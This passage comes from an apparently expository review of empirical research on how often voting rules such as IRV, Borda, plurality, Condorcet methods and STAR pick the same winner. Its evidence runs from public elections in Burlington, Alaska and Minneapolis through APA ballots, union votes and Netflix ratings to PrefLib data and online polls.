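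Calia and colleagues attribute this mainly to the association publishing each writer's vote, which puts pressure on writers to follow a consensus. They don't test this explanation. The writers also judge the same season from the same statistics, so they might well agree just as much if their votes were secret.

The clearest exception was the 2016 Cy Young Award for the best pitcher in the American League. Of 30 writers, 14 put Justin Verlander first and 8 put Rick Porcello first. But all 16 who didn't put Verlander first ranked Porcello above him, and two of them left Verlander off their five-place ballots. Porcello wins under Borda, IRV, Baldwin, Condorcet and the association's scoring. Calia and colleagues wonder whether some writers ranked Verlander lower on purpose to help Porcello, but they found no evidence of it.

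### When IRV elects another rule's last choice

Agreement rates count all disagreements equally, whether the IRV winner comes a close second or last under the other rule. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* measures the extreme case, in which the IRV winner comes last by Borda score, Bucklin order or number of last-place rankings.

The paper uses three-candidate contests, but only 185 of its elections had exactly three official candidates, including those in the condensed Scottish data. For all the others, McCune and Wilson ran IRV until three candidates were left. They then filled in the ballots that ranked only one of the three. If 60% of A's other supporters put B second and 40% put C second, for instance, 60% of the A-only ballots got B as their second choice and 40% got C. The last row of the table gives the rates for random tallies under impartial anonymous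 culture.

| Elections | IRV winner has the lowest Borda score | IRV winner is last under Bucklin | IRV winner has the most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (325) | 0.3% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Scotland (1,128) | 1.5% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Scotland, one candidate per party (1,128) | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| United States (401) | 0.2% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Random tallies | 1.8% | 5.0% | 6.4% |

The American rates are well below the random ones. The unmodified Scottish rates are not, and on two of the three measures they are higher. Keeping one candidate per party removes most of the excess, so the excess probably comes from parties running several candidates for several seats. Reducing the field to three candidates probably makes these outcomes more common too. The weakest candidate is much less likely to win when there are four or more.

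On the ballots as cast, such results are even rarer. The IRV winner came last under Bucklin in 2 of the 401 American elections and in none of the Australian ones. For Borda, the number depends on how the count scores candidates left off a ballot. If they share the remaining points equally, IRV never elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in either country. If each gets one point, as if ranked second, IRV elected that candidate twice in Australia and once in the United States.

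The two Australian cases show that a candidate who comes last by one measure is not always weak. In the 2021 mayoral race in Hunters Hill, a Condorcet winner lost under IRV, which McCune and Wilson describe as a centre squeeze. In the 2015 state election in Lismore, the candidate with the lowest Borda score was both the IRV winner and the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner cannot have the lowest Borda score when ballots are complete. This one did only because the Borda count gave points to candidates whom voters had left unranked.

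### Burlington, Alaska and Minneapolis

The best-known American case is Burlington's 2009 election, in which plurality elects Wright, IRV elects Kiss and Condorcet methods elect Montroll. The table shows the ballots as given by Graham-Squire and McCune, once only these three candidates were left.

| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
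| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |

Wright led Kiss by 315 first places. But 1,332 of Montroll's ballots then went to Kiss and only 767 to Wright, so Kiss won by 4,314 votes to 4,064. Calia and colleagues print Wright's total as 4,067, which is Montroll's total against Kiss and looks like a copying mistake. The ballots in the table give 3,297 + 767 = 4,064, and Kiss wins with either total.

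Montroll won both head-to-head contests because of second choices. Wright's supporters who named a second choice preferred Montroll to Kiss by three to one, and Kiss's supporters preferred Montroll to Wright by more than five to one. IRV never counted these preferences, because Wright and Kiss were still in the race when Montroll was eliminated. Bucklin counts them and elects Montroll easily, since 6,110 of the 8,833 ballots rank him first or second.

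Kiss could also have lost the election by gaining first places, which voting theorists call a monotonicity paradox. Suppose 750 of Wright's supporters, 450 with no second choice and 300 with Kiss second, had moved Kiss to first place. Wright would then have had 2,547 first places, seven fewer than Montroll, and would have dropped out instead of Montroll. Montroll would have beaten Kiss in the final round by 4,067 to 3,927.

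Burlington's voters repealed IRV in 2010, then brought it back for city council elections in 2021. Graham-Squire and McCune found a monotonicity paradox, a Condorcet winner who lost, a spoiler or some other opening for strategic voting in only eight of their 182 elections. But they point to Burlington as evidence that a single failure can have large consequences.

In Alaska's August 2022 special election for the House, plurality and IRV both picked Mary Peltola, a Democrat, although Nick Begich, a Republican, was the Condorcet winner. Peltola had about 75,800 first-choice votes, ahead of Sarah Palin, the other Republican, with about 59,000 and Begich with about 53,800. IRV eliminated Begich, and Peltola then beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. Head to head, Begich would have beaten Peltola by about 88,000 to 79,400 and Palin by a wide margin. A study that compared only plurality and IRV would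 have counted this election as an agreement.

The published totals for Begich against Peltola differ, though Begich wins on each of the figures below. Graham-Squire and McCune give him 93,052 votes, but their own ballot table adds up to 87,888. Fox and Bruyns processed the ballots slightly differently, and their table gives 87,989.

If 5,400 of the people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated before Begich, who would then have beaten Peltola. These voters would have got their second choice instead of their third. The same three candidates ran again in November, along with a fourth who got less than 2% of the vote. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner as well as the IRV winner.

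The 2021 election for Ward 2 of the Minneapolis city council is harder to judge because it had no Condorcet winner. With three candidates left, Yusra Arab had 3,236 votes, Robin Worlobah 2,879 and Cam Gordon 2,800. IRV eliminated Gordon, and Worlobah then beat Arab by 19 votes, 4,056 to 4,037. But Gordon would have beaten Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, so the majorities form a cycle.

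Plurality and Bucklin both elect Arab. So does minimax, because Arab's only defeat is by 19 votes. The Borda result depends on how many points unranked candidates get. With two points for a first place, one for a second and none for unranked candidates, Arab comes first and Worlobah last. If each unranked candidate gets one point instead, Worlobah comes first and Arab last.

Cycles can also occur among the losing candidates without affecting the winner. McCune and McCune found this in two New York City council primaries from 2021, in districts 27 and 32, which both had a Condorcet winner.

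Graham-Squire and McCune leave the Minneapolis election out of their rate of missed Condorcet winners, so the rate covers 181 elections instead of 182.

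## How often do they disagree in professional bodies and opinion surveys?

Public elections include many one-sided races, in which every rule picks the same winner. Presidential elections at the American Psychological Association (APA) give the rules more chance to disagree. Members rank as many of the candidates as they like, and the association counts the ballots by IRV. According to *APA Election FAQs* (2026), a guide from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), every election since 1996 has taken at least three rounds of counting, except one that took two. No candidate had a majority of first places in any of these elections, so the rules could have disagreed every year.

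Plurality, Borda and Condorcet methods picked the same winner in seven of the eight elections from 1998 to 2005. Studies of British unions and of opinion surveys also found that most rules usually agree, though plurality often differs from the rest.

### The psychologists' ballots

Researchers have used APA ballots to compare voting rules since at least the 1980s. Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs (1984) examined five APA presidential elections in *Social choice observed*. Coombs had earlier proposed a voting rule that works like IRV but in each round removes the candidate with the most last-place rankings.

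*The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (Regenwetter, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared Condorcet, Borda and plurality on the four elections from 1998 to 2001. The ballots were useful because they recorded many people's rankings of five candidates, and those rankings were probably sincere. The three rules agreed much more than the researchers had expected from the theoretical literature.

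Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, in *Behavioural social choice* (2009), added the next four elections and tested how far the results depended on small changes in the ballots. They drew 10,000 random samples from each year's ballots and applied all three rules to every sample. Each sample had as many ballots as the real election, and the same ballot could be drawn more than once. This procedure, called a bootstrap, imitates accidents of turnout, ballot marking and counting. If a candidate wins in nearly all the samples, such accidents probably did not decide the election.

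They also interpreted incomplete ballots in two ways. The "weak order" reading assumes that a voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one and is indifferent among the unranked. The "Zwicker" reading, named after the mathematician who suggested it, counts a preference between two candidates only if the voter ranked both.

The table shows the most common order of the candidates, numbered 1 to 5, under the weak order reading. The last two columns show how often all three rules elected the same candidate in the resampled elections.

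| Year | Condorcet | Borda | Plurality | Same winner, weak order | Same winner, Zwicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1999 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 4, 3, 1, 2, 5 | 4, 3, 1, 5, 2 | 79% | 84% |
| 2000 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 1, 4 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2001 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 | 5, 3, 1, 2, 4 | over 99% | over 99% |
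| 2002 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 3 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 3 | 5, 4, 2, 1, 3 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2003 | 4, 2, 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 5, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 5, 1 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2004 | 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 5, 3, 2 | 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2005 | 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 | 2, 1, 4, 5, 3 | 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 | 2% | 63% |

The rules pick different winners only in 2005, when plurality elects candidate 1 while Borda and Condorcet elect candidate 2. This disagreement looks less certain under the Zwicker reading, probably because a ballot that ranks only one candidate is counted as containing no preference. A real plurality election would count those ballots, so the weak order figure is the better guide to what plurality would have done.

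The three rules agree less often on the full order than on the winner. Condorcet and Borda give the same order in seven of the eight years, but all three rules do so only in 2001 and 2002. In 1998, candidate 5 comes second under plurality and last under the other two rules. In every year and under both readings, nearly all the samples had no cycle.

Popov, Popova and Regenwetter (2014), in *Consensus in organizations*, extended the work to twelve elections and seven rules, adding IRV, plurality with runoff, Coombs's rule and antiplurality, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. The elections ran from 1998 to 2009 and had between 13,318 and 20,239 voters, according to PrefLib's *APA Election Data* (2017). The rules agreed "remarkably well", especially about the best and worst candidates, and the paper reported almost no trace of a cycle. Popova (2012), in *The robust beauty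 of APA presidential elections*, had already applied the same seven rules to thirteen elections and found that the rules often agreed on the full order of candidates too.

In Popov and colleagues' study, the agreement also held in fairly small samples of ballots. This is a harder test than resampling at full size, because a narrow lead that survives among 17,000 ballots can easily disappear in a sample of a few hundred.

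These studies reuse the same elections. The four from the 2007 study are among the later eight, and those eight are among the twelve. Apart from the five elections in the 1984 study, the evidence comes from about a dozen contests in one organisation. Drawing 10,000 samples from each contest shows how secure its result is but doesn't increase the number of contests studied.

### Did theorists exaggerate the conflict?

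Regenwetter and colleagues argue that theorists have made conflict between voting rules look much more common than it is. They mainly criticize drawing voters from a population in which the candidates are exactly tied, as in the impartial culture model. They call such a population a "culture of indifference", and any winner in a sample from it is due to chance.

They prove that almost any other population behaves differently. Suppose a rule gives points for positions on the ballot, as Borda and plurality do, and no two candidates have the same average score in the population. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the election reproduces the population's order of candidates approaches 100%. By the law of large numbers, if A's average score is even slightly higher than B's in the population, it will almost certainly be higher in a large enough sample too. Earlier work by some of the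 same researchers had shown this for head-to-head majorities.

If plurality and Borda favour different candidates in the population, adding voters makes the disagreement more certain, so the theorem does not show that different rules will agree. The 2005 APA election had more than 14,000 voters, and under the weak order reading the three rules still disagreed in 98% of samples. Conflict can also be frequent without assuming exact ties. In McCune and colleagues' Michigan simulations, which made no such assumption, IRV and the Condorcet method disagreed about 35% of the time.

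The evidence against the older theory therefore comes mainly from the ballots. In simulations with random ballots and five candidates, Condorcet, Borda and plurality all picked the same winner between 34% and 46% of the time, depending on how the researchers generated and read the ballots. The three rules agreed in seven of the eight APA elections. If the rate were 46%, the chance of seven or more agreements in eight independent elections would be about 2%. Psychologists' preferences clearly don't resemble the random ballots, but these elections don't show how often the rules would agree in an organisation with different members or a different way of nominating candidates.

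### The 2007 election

The APA's 2007 election shows how much can depend on a small detail of the count. James Bray won under IRV and was also the plurality and Condorcet winner. But Calia and colleagues found that Borda and Baldwin would both have elected another candidate, who is not named in the ballot data. The table compares the two candidates. Its last row uses a different Borda scale and is calculated from the figures above it.

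| Measure | Bray | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| First places | 4,126 | 3,929 |
| Second places | 2,442 | 2,626 |
| Ballots that rank the candidate | 10,710 | 10,914 |
| Share of the head-to-head vote | 50.99% | 49.01% |
| Borda points, from 5 for first place to 1 for fifth | 39,424 | 39,518 |
| Borda points, from 4 for first place to 0 for fifth | 28,714 | 28,604 |

Bray had 31% of the first-place votes but beat each of the other three candidates with between 59% and 72% of the head-to-head vote. Bray's lead over the rival was much smaller, between 216 and 264 votes, depending on how many of the 13,318 ballots ranked neither of them.

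The rival led Bray by 94 Borda points, or 0.24%, because the rival appeared on 204 more ballots. Calia and colleagues gave one point for a fifth place and nothing to an unranked candidate, so ranking a candidate last helped them more than leaving them off. On the scale from 4 to 0, each candidate loses one point for every ballot that ranks them, and Bray wins by 110 points.

If every ballot had been complete, changing the scale would have taken the same number of points from both candidates and could not have affected the result. Because some ballots were incomplete, the change produces a different Borda winner, so whether 2007 counts as a disagreement between Borda and IRV depends on the scale the researcher chooses.

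The Borda lead is also less secure than Bray's lead in the other counts. If someone resampled the 2007 ballots as Regenwetter and colleagues did for earlier years, Bray would stay ahead of the rival in first places, and head-to-head, in about 98% of samples. The 94-point Borda lead would reverse in at least one sample in seven, and probably far more often. At least 8,055 voters put one of the two candidates first, and each of those ballots gives one of them at least one point more than the other. That alone makes the standard deviation of the lead about 90 points, and many of those ballots increase it further because they separate the candidates by several points.

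### British unions and associations

Levin and Nalebuff (1995), in *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, applied nine voting rules to 30 British union elections. Seven of the rules picked the same top candidate as one another in each election. Plurality "frequently" picked someone else, and the single transferable vote (which is IRV when there is one seat to fill) did so "occasionally". Levin and Nalebuff don't report how many times either happened.

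The seven rules that agreed were Borda, Copeland, minimax, Kemeny, minimum violations and two methods borrowed from sports. Minimum violations ranks candidates so that the ranking contradicts as few head-to-head results as possible, whatever their margins. The sports methods give a candidate more credit for doing well against strong opponents than against weak ones.

Four of the seven rules (Copeland, minimax, Kemeny and minimum violations) are Condorcet methods, so they had to agree on the winner in most of these elections. It is more informative that Borda and the two sports methods agreed with them. The rankings below first place varied by rule. According to Levin and Nalebuff, the seven rules differed essentially only when there was a cycle, and no cycle changed the winner.

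Calia and colleagues also used union ballots from a collection by the economist Nicolaus Tideman, and found that Borda missed the Condorcet winner in 10.6% of the union elections that had one. At that rate, a set of 30 elections would contain about three disagreements, but Levin and Nalebuff found none.

Chance could explain the gap, and so could the treatment of unranked candidates. Levin and Nalebuff treated unranked candidates as tied for last place and calculated Borda scores from the head-to-head counts. Calia and colleagues used a scale that gives candidates an extra point for being ranked. Using that scale changed the Borda winner in the APA's 2007 election, and it may have caused some of Borda's misses in their results.

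Felsenthal, Maoz and Rapoport (1993) also used Tideman's ballots, in a study of 37 elections at British trade unions, professional associations and non-profit organisations. They compared six procedures: plurality with one vote per person, plurality with as many votes per person as there are seats, approval voting, Borda, IRV (repeated when there are several seats to fill), and the single transferable vote. They judged the procedures against two general and five specific criteria, including electing Condorcet winners and avoiding Condorcet losers.

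Single-vote plurality did worse than the other five procedures, which did not differ significantly from one another. About 5.5% of the candidates elected by plurality were Condorcet losers. The other five procedures may still have elected different people, since two procedures can fail equally often but in different elections. The sample of 37 elections is also too small to detect a modest difference in quality. Only 12 of them filled a single seat, so most of the evidence concerns elections with several winners.

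Approval voting lets each person approve any number of candidates and elects the one with the most approvals. Ranked ballots don't show where a voter would stop approving, so the approval results also depend on the researchers' assumption that people would approve about half the candidates, or more when over half could win seats.

### Approval and STAR in opinion surveys

*What difference does a voting rule make?* (Song, 2023) reports the widest range of disagreement. It compares rules on 1,022 surveys from the Politbarometer, a long-running German opinion poll, and on 115 local American elections. Minimax and STAR disagreed least often, in 0.39% of cases, and plurality and approval most often, in 24.41%. All 115 elections and all but one of the surveys had a Condorcet winner.

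STAR stands for "score then automatic runoff". Each voter scores every candidate, usually from 0 to 5. The two candidates with the highest total scores go into a runoff, and the one that more voters scored above the other wins. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) propose it as a replacement for plurality and IRV in government elections.

Suppose the 100 voters from the start of this report each give 5 points to their first choice, 3 to their second and 0 to their third. C gets 358 points, B gets 224 and A gets 218. C and B go into the final, and C wins by 66 votes to 34.

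STAR and minimax usually agree because minimax always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and STAR does too if that candidate has one of the two highest total scores and so reaches the final. Almost all of Song's profiles had a Condorcet winner, so the 0.39% of cases in which the two rules disagree should mostly be ones where that candidate came third or lower on total score. The figure also depends on whether the head-to-head counts and the scores reflect the same preferences.

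STAR and approval voting need more information than rankings provide. A ranking shows that someone prefers A to B, but not how many points each would get or whether the person would approve of both. Politbarometer respondents rate parties from −5 to +5, which can supply scores as well as rankings. Turning those ratings into approvals still requires a cut-off, such as any rating above zero or above the respondent's own average. The American ballots contain only rankings, so a researcher has to assume both the scores and the cut-off.

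Plurality and approval can agree or disagree on the same rankings, depending on how many options voters are assumed to approve. In the 100-ballot example, A wins under both rules if all voters approve only their first choice, but C wins under approval, with 100 approvals, if they all approve their top two. If only some voters approve their second choice, and they make up the same share of each group, C overtakes A once that share passes 13%. The 24.41% is therefore best read as the rate for one way of deriving approvals, and another could give a quite different figure.

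The 1,022 surveys are also too similar to count as independent contests. The combined Politbarometer data cover 1977 to 2019, or about 24 surveys a year on much the same parties. Preferences change little from month to month, so a disagreement between two rules can recur in survey after survey. Song's rates are still good evidence about German public opinion over those four decades.

*Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners* (Regenwetter and Grofman, 1998) estimates voters' rankings from approval ballots cast in 10 three-candidate elections and mock elections, at bodies such as the Mathematical Association of America and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The method assumes that the number of candidates a person approves is unrelated to how that person ranks them, and it suited seven of the 10 elections.

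In all seven elections, approval would have chosen the Borda winner, and it would have chosen the Condorcet winner whenever one existed. A cycle was possible in only one of them. This study has the advantage of real approval votes, which the others lack, but its rankings are estimates. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002) warn that majority preferences reconstructed in this way "can completely depend on the chosen model".

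### Asking voters for grades

A survey can avoid some of these assumptions by asking the same people to express their preferences in several ways. Darmann, Grundner and Klamler did this for *Election outcomes under different ways to announce preferences* (2017), using an exit poll of about 1,000 voters in the 2015 parliamentary election in Styria, an Austrian state. They collected rankings and ratings of the parties and compared plurality, plurality with runoff, IRV, Condorcet, approval, Borda, evaluative voting and majority judgment. In evaluative voting, people grade every option and the highest total wins. Majority judgment also uses grades but elects the option with the highest median.

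Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, used a separate online survey about the same election. They resampled the responses with a bootstrap, as the APA researchers had done, and included several forms of evaluative voting. They found that the rules largely agreed and saw little sign that cycles matter in practice. They present this as support for the economist Gordon Tullock, who had argued since the 1960s that many of the problems in social choice theory don't show up in real life.

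One election with a fixed set of parties can't show how often the rules agree. Respondents to an online survey may also differ from the electorate, and resampling their answers can't correct for people who never took part. In Styria's next election, in 2019, the choice of voting rule did affect the outcome.

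## Does the agreement hold for film ratings, sports rankings and online polls?

Elections and surveys have given researchers a few thousand profiles, most with only a handful of candidates. To get more, some researchers have turned film ratings, race results and league tables into rankings and applied voting rules to them. On Netflix film ratings, the rules agree roughly as often as in public elections. They agree less often on sports results and city statistics, and on ratings of musicians, plurality often fails to pick the Condorcet winner.

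### Netflix ratings

For the Netflix Prize competition, Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from 1 to 5, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith used these ratings to build elections in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, which extended the work Mattei began in *Empirical Evaluation of Voting Rules with Strictly Ordered Preference Data* (2011).

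The researchers treated three films as an election if at least 350 customers had given all three different ratings, which ranked the films. A customer who rated them 5, 3 and 1 counted as a voter, but one who rated them 5, 5 and 1 did not, because two films were tied. To keep the search manageable, the researchers split the films at random into ten groups of 1,777 and combined only films from the same group. They found 14,003,522 elections with three films, typically with about 600 ballots each, and 11,362,358 with four films.

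Cycles were very rare. In the ten groups combined, 0.05% of four-film elections had a cycle through all four films and 0.14% had a cycle among the top three. Another 0.2% had a cycle only among films below the Condorcet winner, which could not affect who won. Ignoring ties, about 99.8% of these elections therefore had a Condorcet winner, compared with 84% for four candidates under impartial anonymous culture. The 99.8% figure is calculated from the paper's counts, while its text gives the share only as above 80%.

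Plurality, Borda and IRV elected the Condorcet winner about 95% of the time on average. 2-approval, in which each voter approves their top two, elected the Condorcet winner least often. With three films, it picked that winner 88% of the time, probably because approving two of the three only shows which one a voter likes least.

Mattei and colleagues also compared each rule's full ranking with Copeland's. Borda and IRV scored about 98%, while plurality scored 92% with three films and 87% with four. The paper describes these figures as the rate at which the rules agree, but they appear to be average Spearman correlations, which don't measure how often the winners matched.

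Customers had a reason to rate films honestly because honest ratings brought them better recommendations. But the way the researchers built the elections probably made agreement more likely. Only about 0.15% of the possible trios had enough ballots, and most of those consisted of films that many people had seen. Leaving out customers who rated two films equally also removed many people with mild preferences. To rank four films without ties on a five-point scale, a customer must have given at least one of them a 1 or 2 and another a 4 or 5.

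Mattei and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias, noting that most people will rate *The Godfather* above *Mega Shark vs. Crocosaurus*, so an election between such films is one-sided. Their comparison with impartial culture, in which all six possible orders are equally likely, also suggests that tastes were widely shared. The real ballots were about as far from an even split as ballots where one order gets 44% and the other five get 11% each.

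The elections also overlap heavily. The average film appears in about 2,400 of the three-film elections, so a single well-liked film can produce thousands of agreements. The fourteen million elections therefore provide much less evidence than fourteen million independent elections would.

Shared tastes explain the lack of cycles better than any single scale on which everyone places the films. The ballots fit such a scale exactly, meaning that nobody ranked one particular film last, in only 1,453 of the 14 million three-film elections. This test is strict, though, because one unusual voter among hundreds is enough to make an election fail it.

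### Laps, weeks and indicators as voters

Netflix ratings can't produce elections with more than five films, because a five-point scale has only five ratings. Researchers who want longer rankings often use PrefLib, a free online library of preference data that Mattei and Walsh introduced in 2013 in *PREFLIB*. It began with 40 data files from five sources and grew to more than 100,000 files from over 40 sources, according to *A PREFLIB.ORG Retrospective*. The library holds ballots from Dublin, Glasgow and Burlington, skating judges' marks, and five-person juries' rankings of statements written by a language model.

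Mattei and Walsh wanted data from "real decision makers regarding things that they care about". They also advised caution in drawing broad conclusions from data that researchers had derived from other data or filled in. In one of the library's datasets, each voter is a British constituency rather than a person. In another, the voters are the events of the Marble League, a tournament in which marbles race one another.

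Long, complete rankings by people are scarce. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that real elections usually have few candidates. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data* (2023), the published version of the study described earlier, Boehmer and Schaar report that only 165 elections in PrefLib had ten or more candidates and not too many ties. They therefore added 7,582 elections of their own, in 25 datasets.

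Boehmer and Schaar compared voting rules on 12 of these datasets. They first deleted voters and options until every remaining voter ranked every remaining option. They then made 500 new elections from each dataset, each time picking an original election at random, drawing 15 of its options, and drawing 30 of its votes with repeats allowed.

The table shows what a "voter" is in each dataset. The last column gives the average number of pairs, out of the 105 that fifteen options make, that two voters in the same election rank in opposite order. Two random rankings would disagree on 52.5 pairs on average.

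| Dataset | Options | One "voter" | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate Fighting Championship | Fighters | A week | 4.4 |
| Spotify, one month | Songs | A day | 8.9 |
| College football, one season | Teams | A week | 11.8 |
| College football, one week | Teams | A media outlet or ranking system | 14.4 |
| Men's tennis | Players | A week | 15.4 |
| Spotify, one day | Songs | A country | 32.1 |
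| Universities | Universities | A criterion | 32.3 |
| Formula 1, one race | Drivers | A lap | 32.8 |
| Formula 1, one season | Drivers | A race | 36.6 |
| Tour de France | Riders | A stage | 37.8 |
| Countries | Countries | A happiness indicator | 43.8 |
| Cities | Cities | A quality-of-life indicator | 49.2 |

None of these voters is a person filling in a ballot. The closest are the media outlets that rank football teams and the Spotify charts, which reflect what millions of people played. Because voters such as laps have no preferences, these data can't show how often rules would disagree over what people want. Boehmer and Schaar reply that people also use voting rules to combine results, for example when several races decide one championship. Their findings apply more directly to that use.

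Many of the voters, such as the weekly tennis rankings, are also near-copies of each other. Tennis players keep the points they win for about a year, so one week's ranking is much like the next. A pair of players changes order about 1.3 times over a year, compared with 4.4 times if the weeks were in random order. Thirty weekly rankings are therefore closer to one opinion repeated thirty times than to thirty separate opinions, and any sensible voting rule will tend to reproduce that opinion.

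Overall, 86% of the resampled elections had a Condorcet winner. The share was around 96% in the first five datasets in the table but only 37% for cities. All 500 city elections come from the same 12 lists, each of which appears two or three times in a typical draw of 30. Two lists based on different indicators order about 54 of the 105 pairs of cities in opposite ways, slightly more than two random rankings would. Boehmer and Schaar suggest that some indicators conflict because big cities tend to have both better access to healthcare and more pollution. The 37% therefore describes one table of statistics and is a poor guide to how often a group of voters would have a Condorcet winner.

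Ties explain much of the shortfall. With 30 voters, two evenly matched options will split the votes 15–15 about 14% of the time. In 8% of all the elections, and 28% of the city ones, no option beat every rival but at least one lost to none. In about 6% of all the elections, and 35% of the city ones, every option lost at least one head-to-head contest.

IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 94% of the elections that had one, plurality with runoff in 93%, and Borda and plurality in 88% each. Boehmer and Schaar found it slightly surprising that Borda did no better than plurality, since Borda uses much more of each ranking. Plurality's lowest rate was 46%, on the cities, where IRV's rate was 60%, and Borda's was 77%, on Formula 1 races and seasons, where the other rules did much better.

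When there was no Condorcet winner, the rules agreed much less often. IRV and plurality with runoff still picked the same option 82% of the time, down from 96% overall, but every other pair's agreement rate fell by 27 to 48 percentage points. The rules then tended to form two groups. Plurality, plurality with runoff and IRV, which all start by counting first places, often agreed with each other, and so did Borda and Copeland, which use the whole ranking.

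Boehmer and Schaar conclude that the rules agree mainly because most elections have a Condorcet winner and the rules usually elect it. They suggest that earlier studies found more agreement because more of the elections they covered had one. However, the lack of a Condorcet winner explains only part of the disagreement between Borda and plurality, which elected different options in 26% of all the elections. Even if their agreement fell by the full 48 points, elections without a Condorcet winner would account for only about 10 of those 26 points. At least three-fifths of their disagreements therefore came from elections with a Condorcet winner that at least one of the two rules did not elect.

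The rules' full rankings matched only weakly, as described earlier, and even more weakly when there was no Condorcet winner. But a weak correlation doesn't always mean the rules conflict. In the fighting data, voters agreed unanimously on the order of 89% of pairs, and every rule except plurality produced similar rankings, with average Spearman correlations of at least 0.63. Plurality's ranking had little in common with the others, probably because almost all first places went to one or two fighters.

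### Online polls

Small groups also rank options in online polls. *BallotRank* proposes a new Condorcet method based on an algorithm for ranking web pages. It compares public elections with polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), a free website for holding ranked votes.

| Source | Polls or elections | Share with a Condorcet winner | Average number of options | Average number of ballots |
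|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVS online polls | 22,309 | 73.62% | 9 | 33 |
| United States | 538 | 99.63% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 98.69% | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 100% | 6 | 48,475 |

The averages for the online polls cover only polls with a Condorcet winner. The American set includes 28 American Psychological Association officer elections, whose ballots were already known to contain very few cycles.

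More than a quarter of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, compared with at most 1.3% of the elections in any of the other sets. Either circular preferences (a cycle) or a tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, and ties are common in groups as small as these. If four people each toss a coin to choose between two options, they split 2–2 in 37.5% of cases. With 70,000 people, an exact tie happens in about 0.3% of cases. *BallotRank* doesn't separate ties from cycles in the polls, so the true rate of cycles could be much lower than 26%.

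CIVS's *Conditions of data release* explains that the data include polls with as few as three voters and test polls, which often contain made-up ballots. To protect privacy, CIVS also removes about 10% of ballots at random, which can turn a one-vote win into a tie. The release leaves out the titles of the polls and the names of the options, so nobody can check whether people were choosing a committee chair or a restaurant.

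Online polls still resemble many everyday group decisions more closely than a mayoral election does, and they show that a Condorcet winner is much less certain to exist when a small group has many options. *BallotRank* does not report how often plurality, IRV and Borda agreed in these polls. It used the polls that had a Condorcet winner to test its own method, which found that winner every time.

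The number of voters per option doesn't explain these differences by itself. The online polls with a Condorcet winner had nearly seven voters per option on average, while Boehmer and Schaar's elections had only two. Yet a Condorcet winner was more common in Boehmer and Schaar's data, probably because so many of their voters gave nearly identical rankings.

Some rules can also agree when there is no Condorcet winner. For the 16 American and Scottish elections without one, *BallotRank* compared minimax with ranked pairs and Schulze, two Condorcet methods that resolve cycles by giving priority to larger majorities. Apart from two ties, the three methods always picked the same candidate. This agreement is unsurprising for cycles of three candidates, where all three methods choose the one with the narrowest defeat.

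One of the American cases was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. In head-to-head comparisons, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. All three methods elect Hutchinson, who also won under IRV.

The other was the Minneapolis council election described earlier. *BallotRank* lists Worlobah as the winner under all three methods, but this appears to be a mistake. Arab had the narrowest defeat by the paper's own margins, so all three should elect Arab.

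### When a Condorcet winner is not enough

Boehmer and Schaar argue that the familiar claim that voting rules agree in practice seems to hold only when there is a Condorcet winner, many voters per option, or both. Netflix elections and public elections usually meet both conditions, and the rules mostly agree in these elections.

Ratings of musicians also meet both conditions, but the rules often miss the Condorcet winner in this data. In *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, Hansen built 61,566 elections from ratings by users of Yahoo's music service. Each election had seven artists and at least 60,000 voters, or more than 8,500 voters per artist. Only 70 of the elections (0.11%) had no Condorcet winner.

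| Rule | Share of Condorcet winners elected |
|---|---|
| Plurality | 60.6% |
| 2-approval | 71.2% |
| Highest total rating | 77.4% |
| Borda | 81.5% |
| Random pairs | 95.4% |

Under random pairs, Hansen's own proposal, each voter compares only three of the 21 possible pairs of artists, chosen at random, and the artists are then scored as in Copeland. It did best because it estimates the same head-to-head results that define a Condorcet winner. The other rules did about as well as in an older simulation of random voters with seven candidates, in which plurality elected 52% of Condorcet winners and Borda 85%. In that simulation, 36% of elections had no Condorcet winner. Cycles were almost absent from the music ratings, but plurality and Borda were not much more reliable there.

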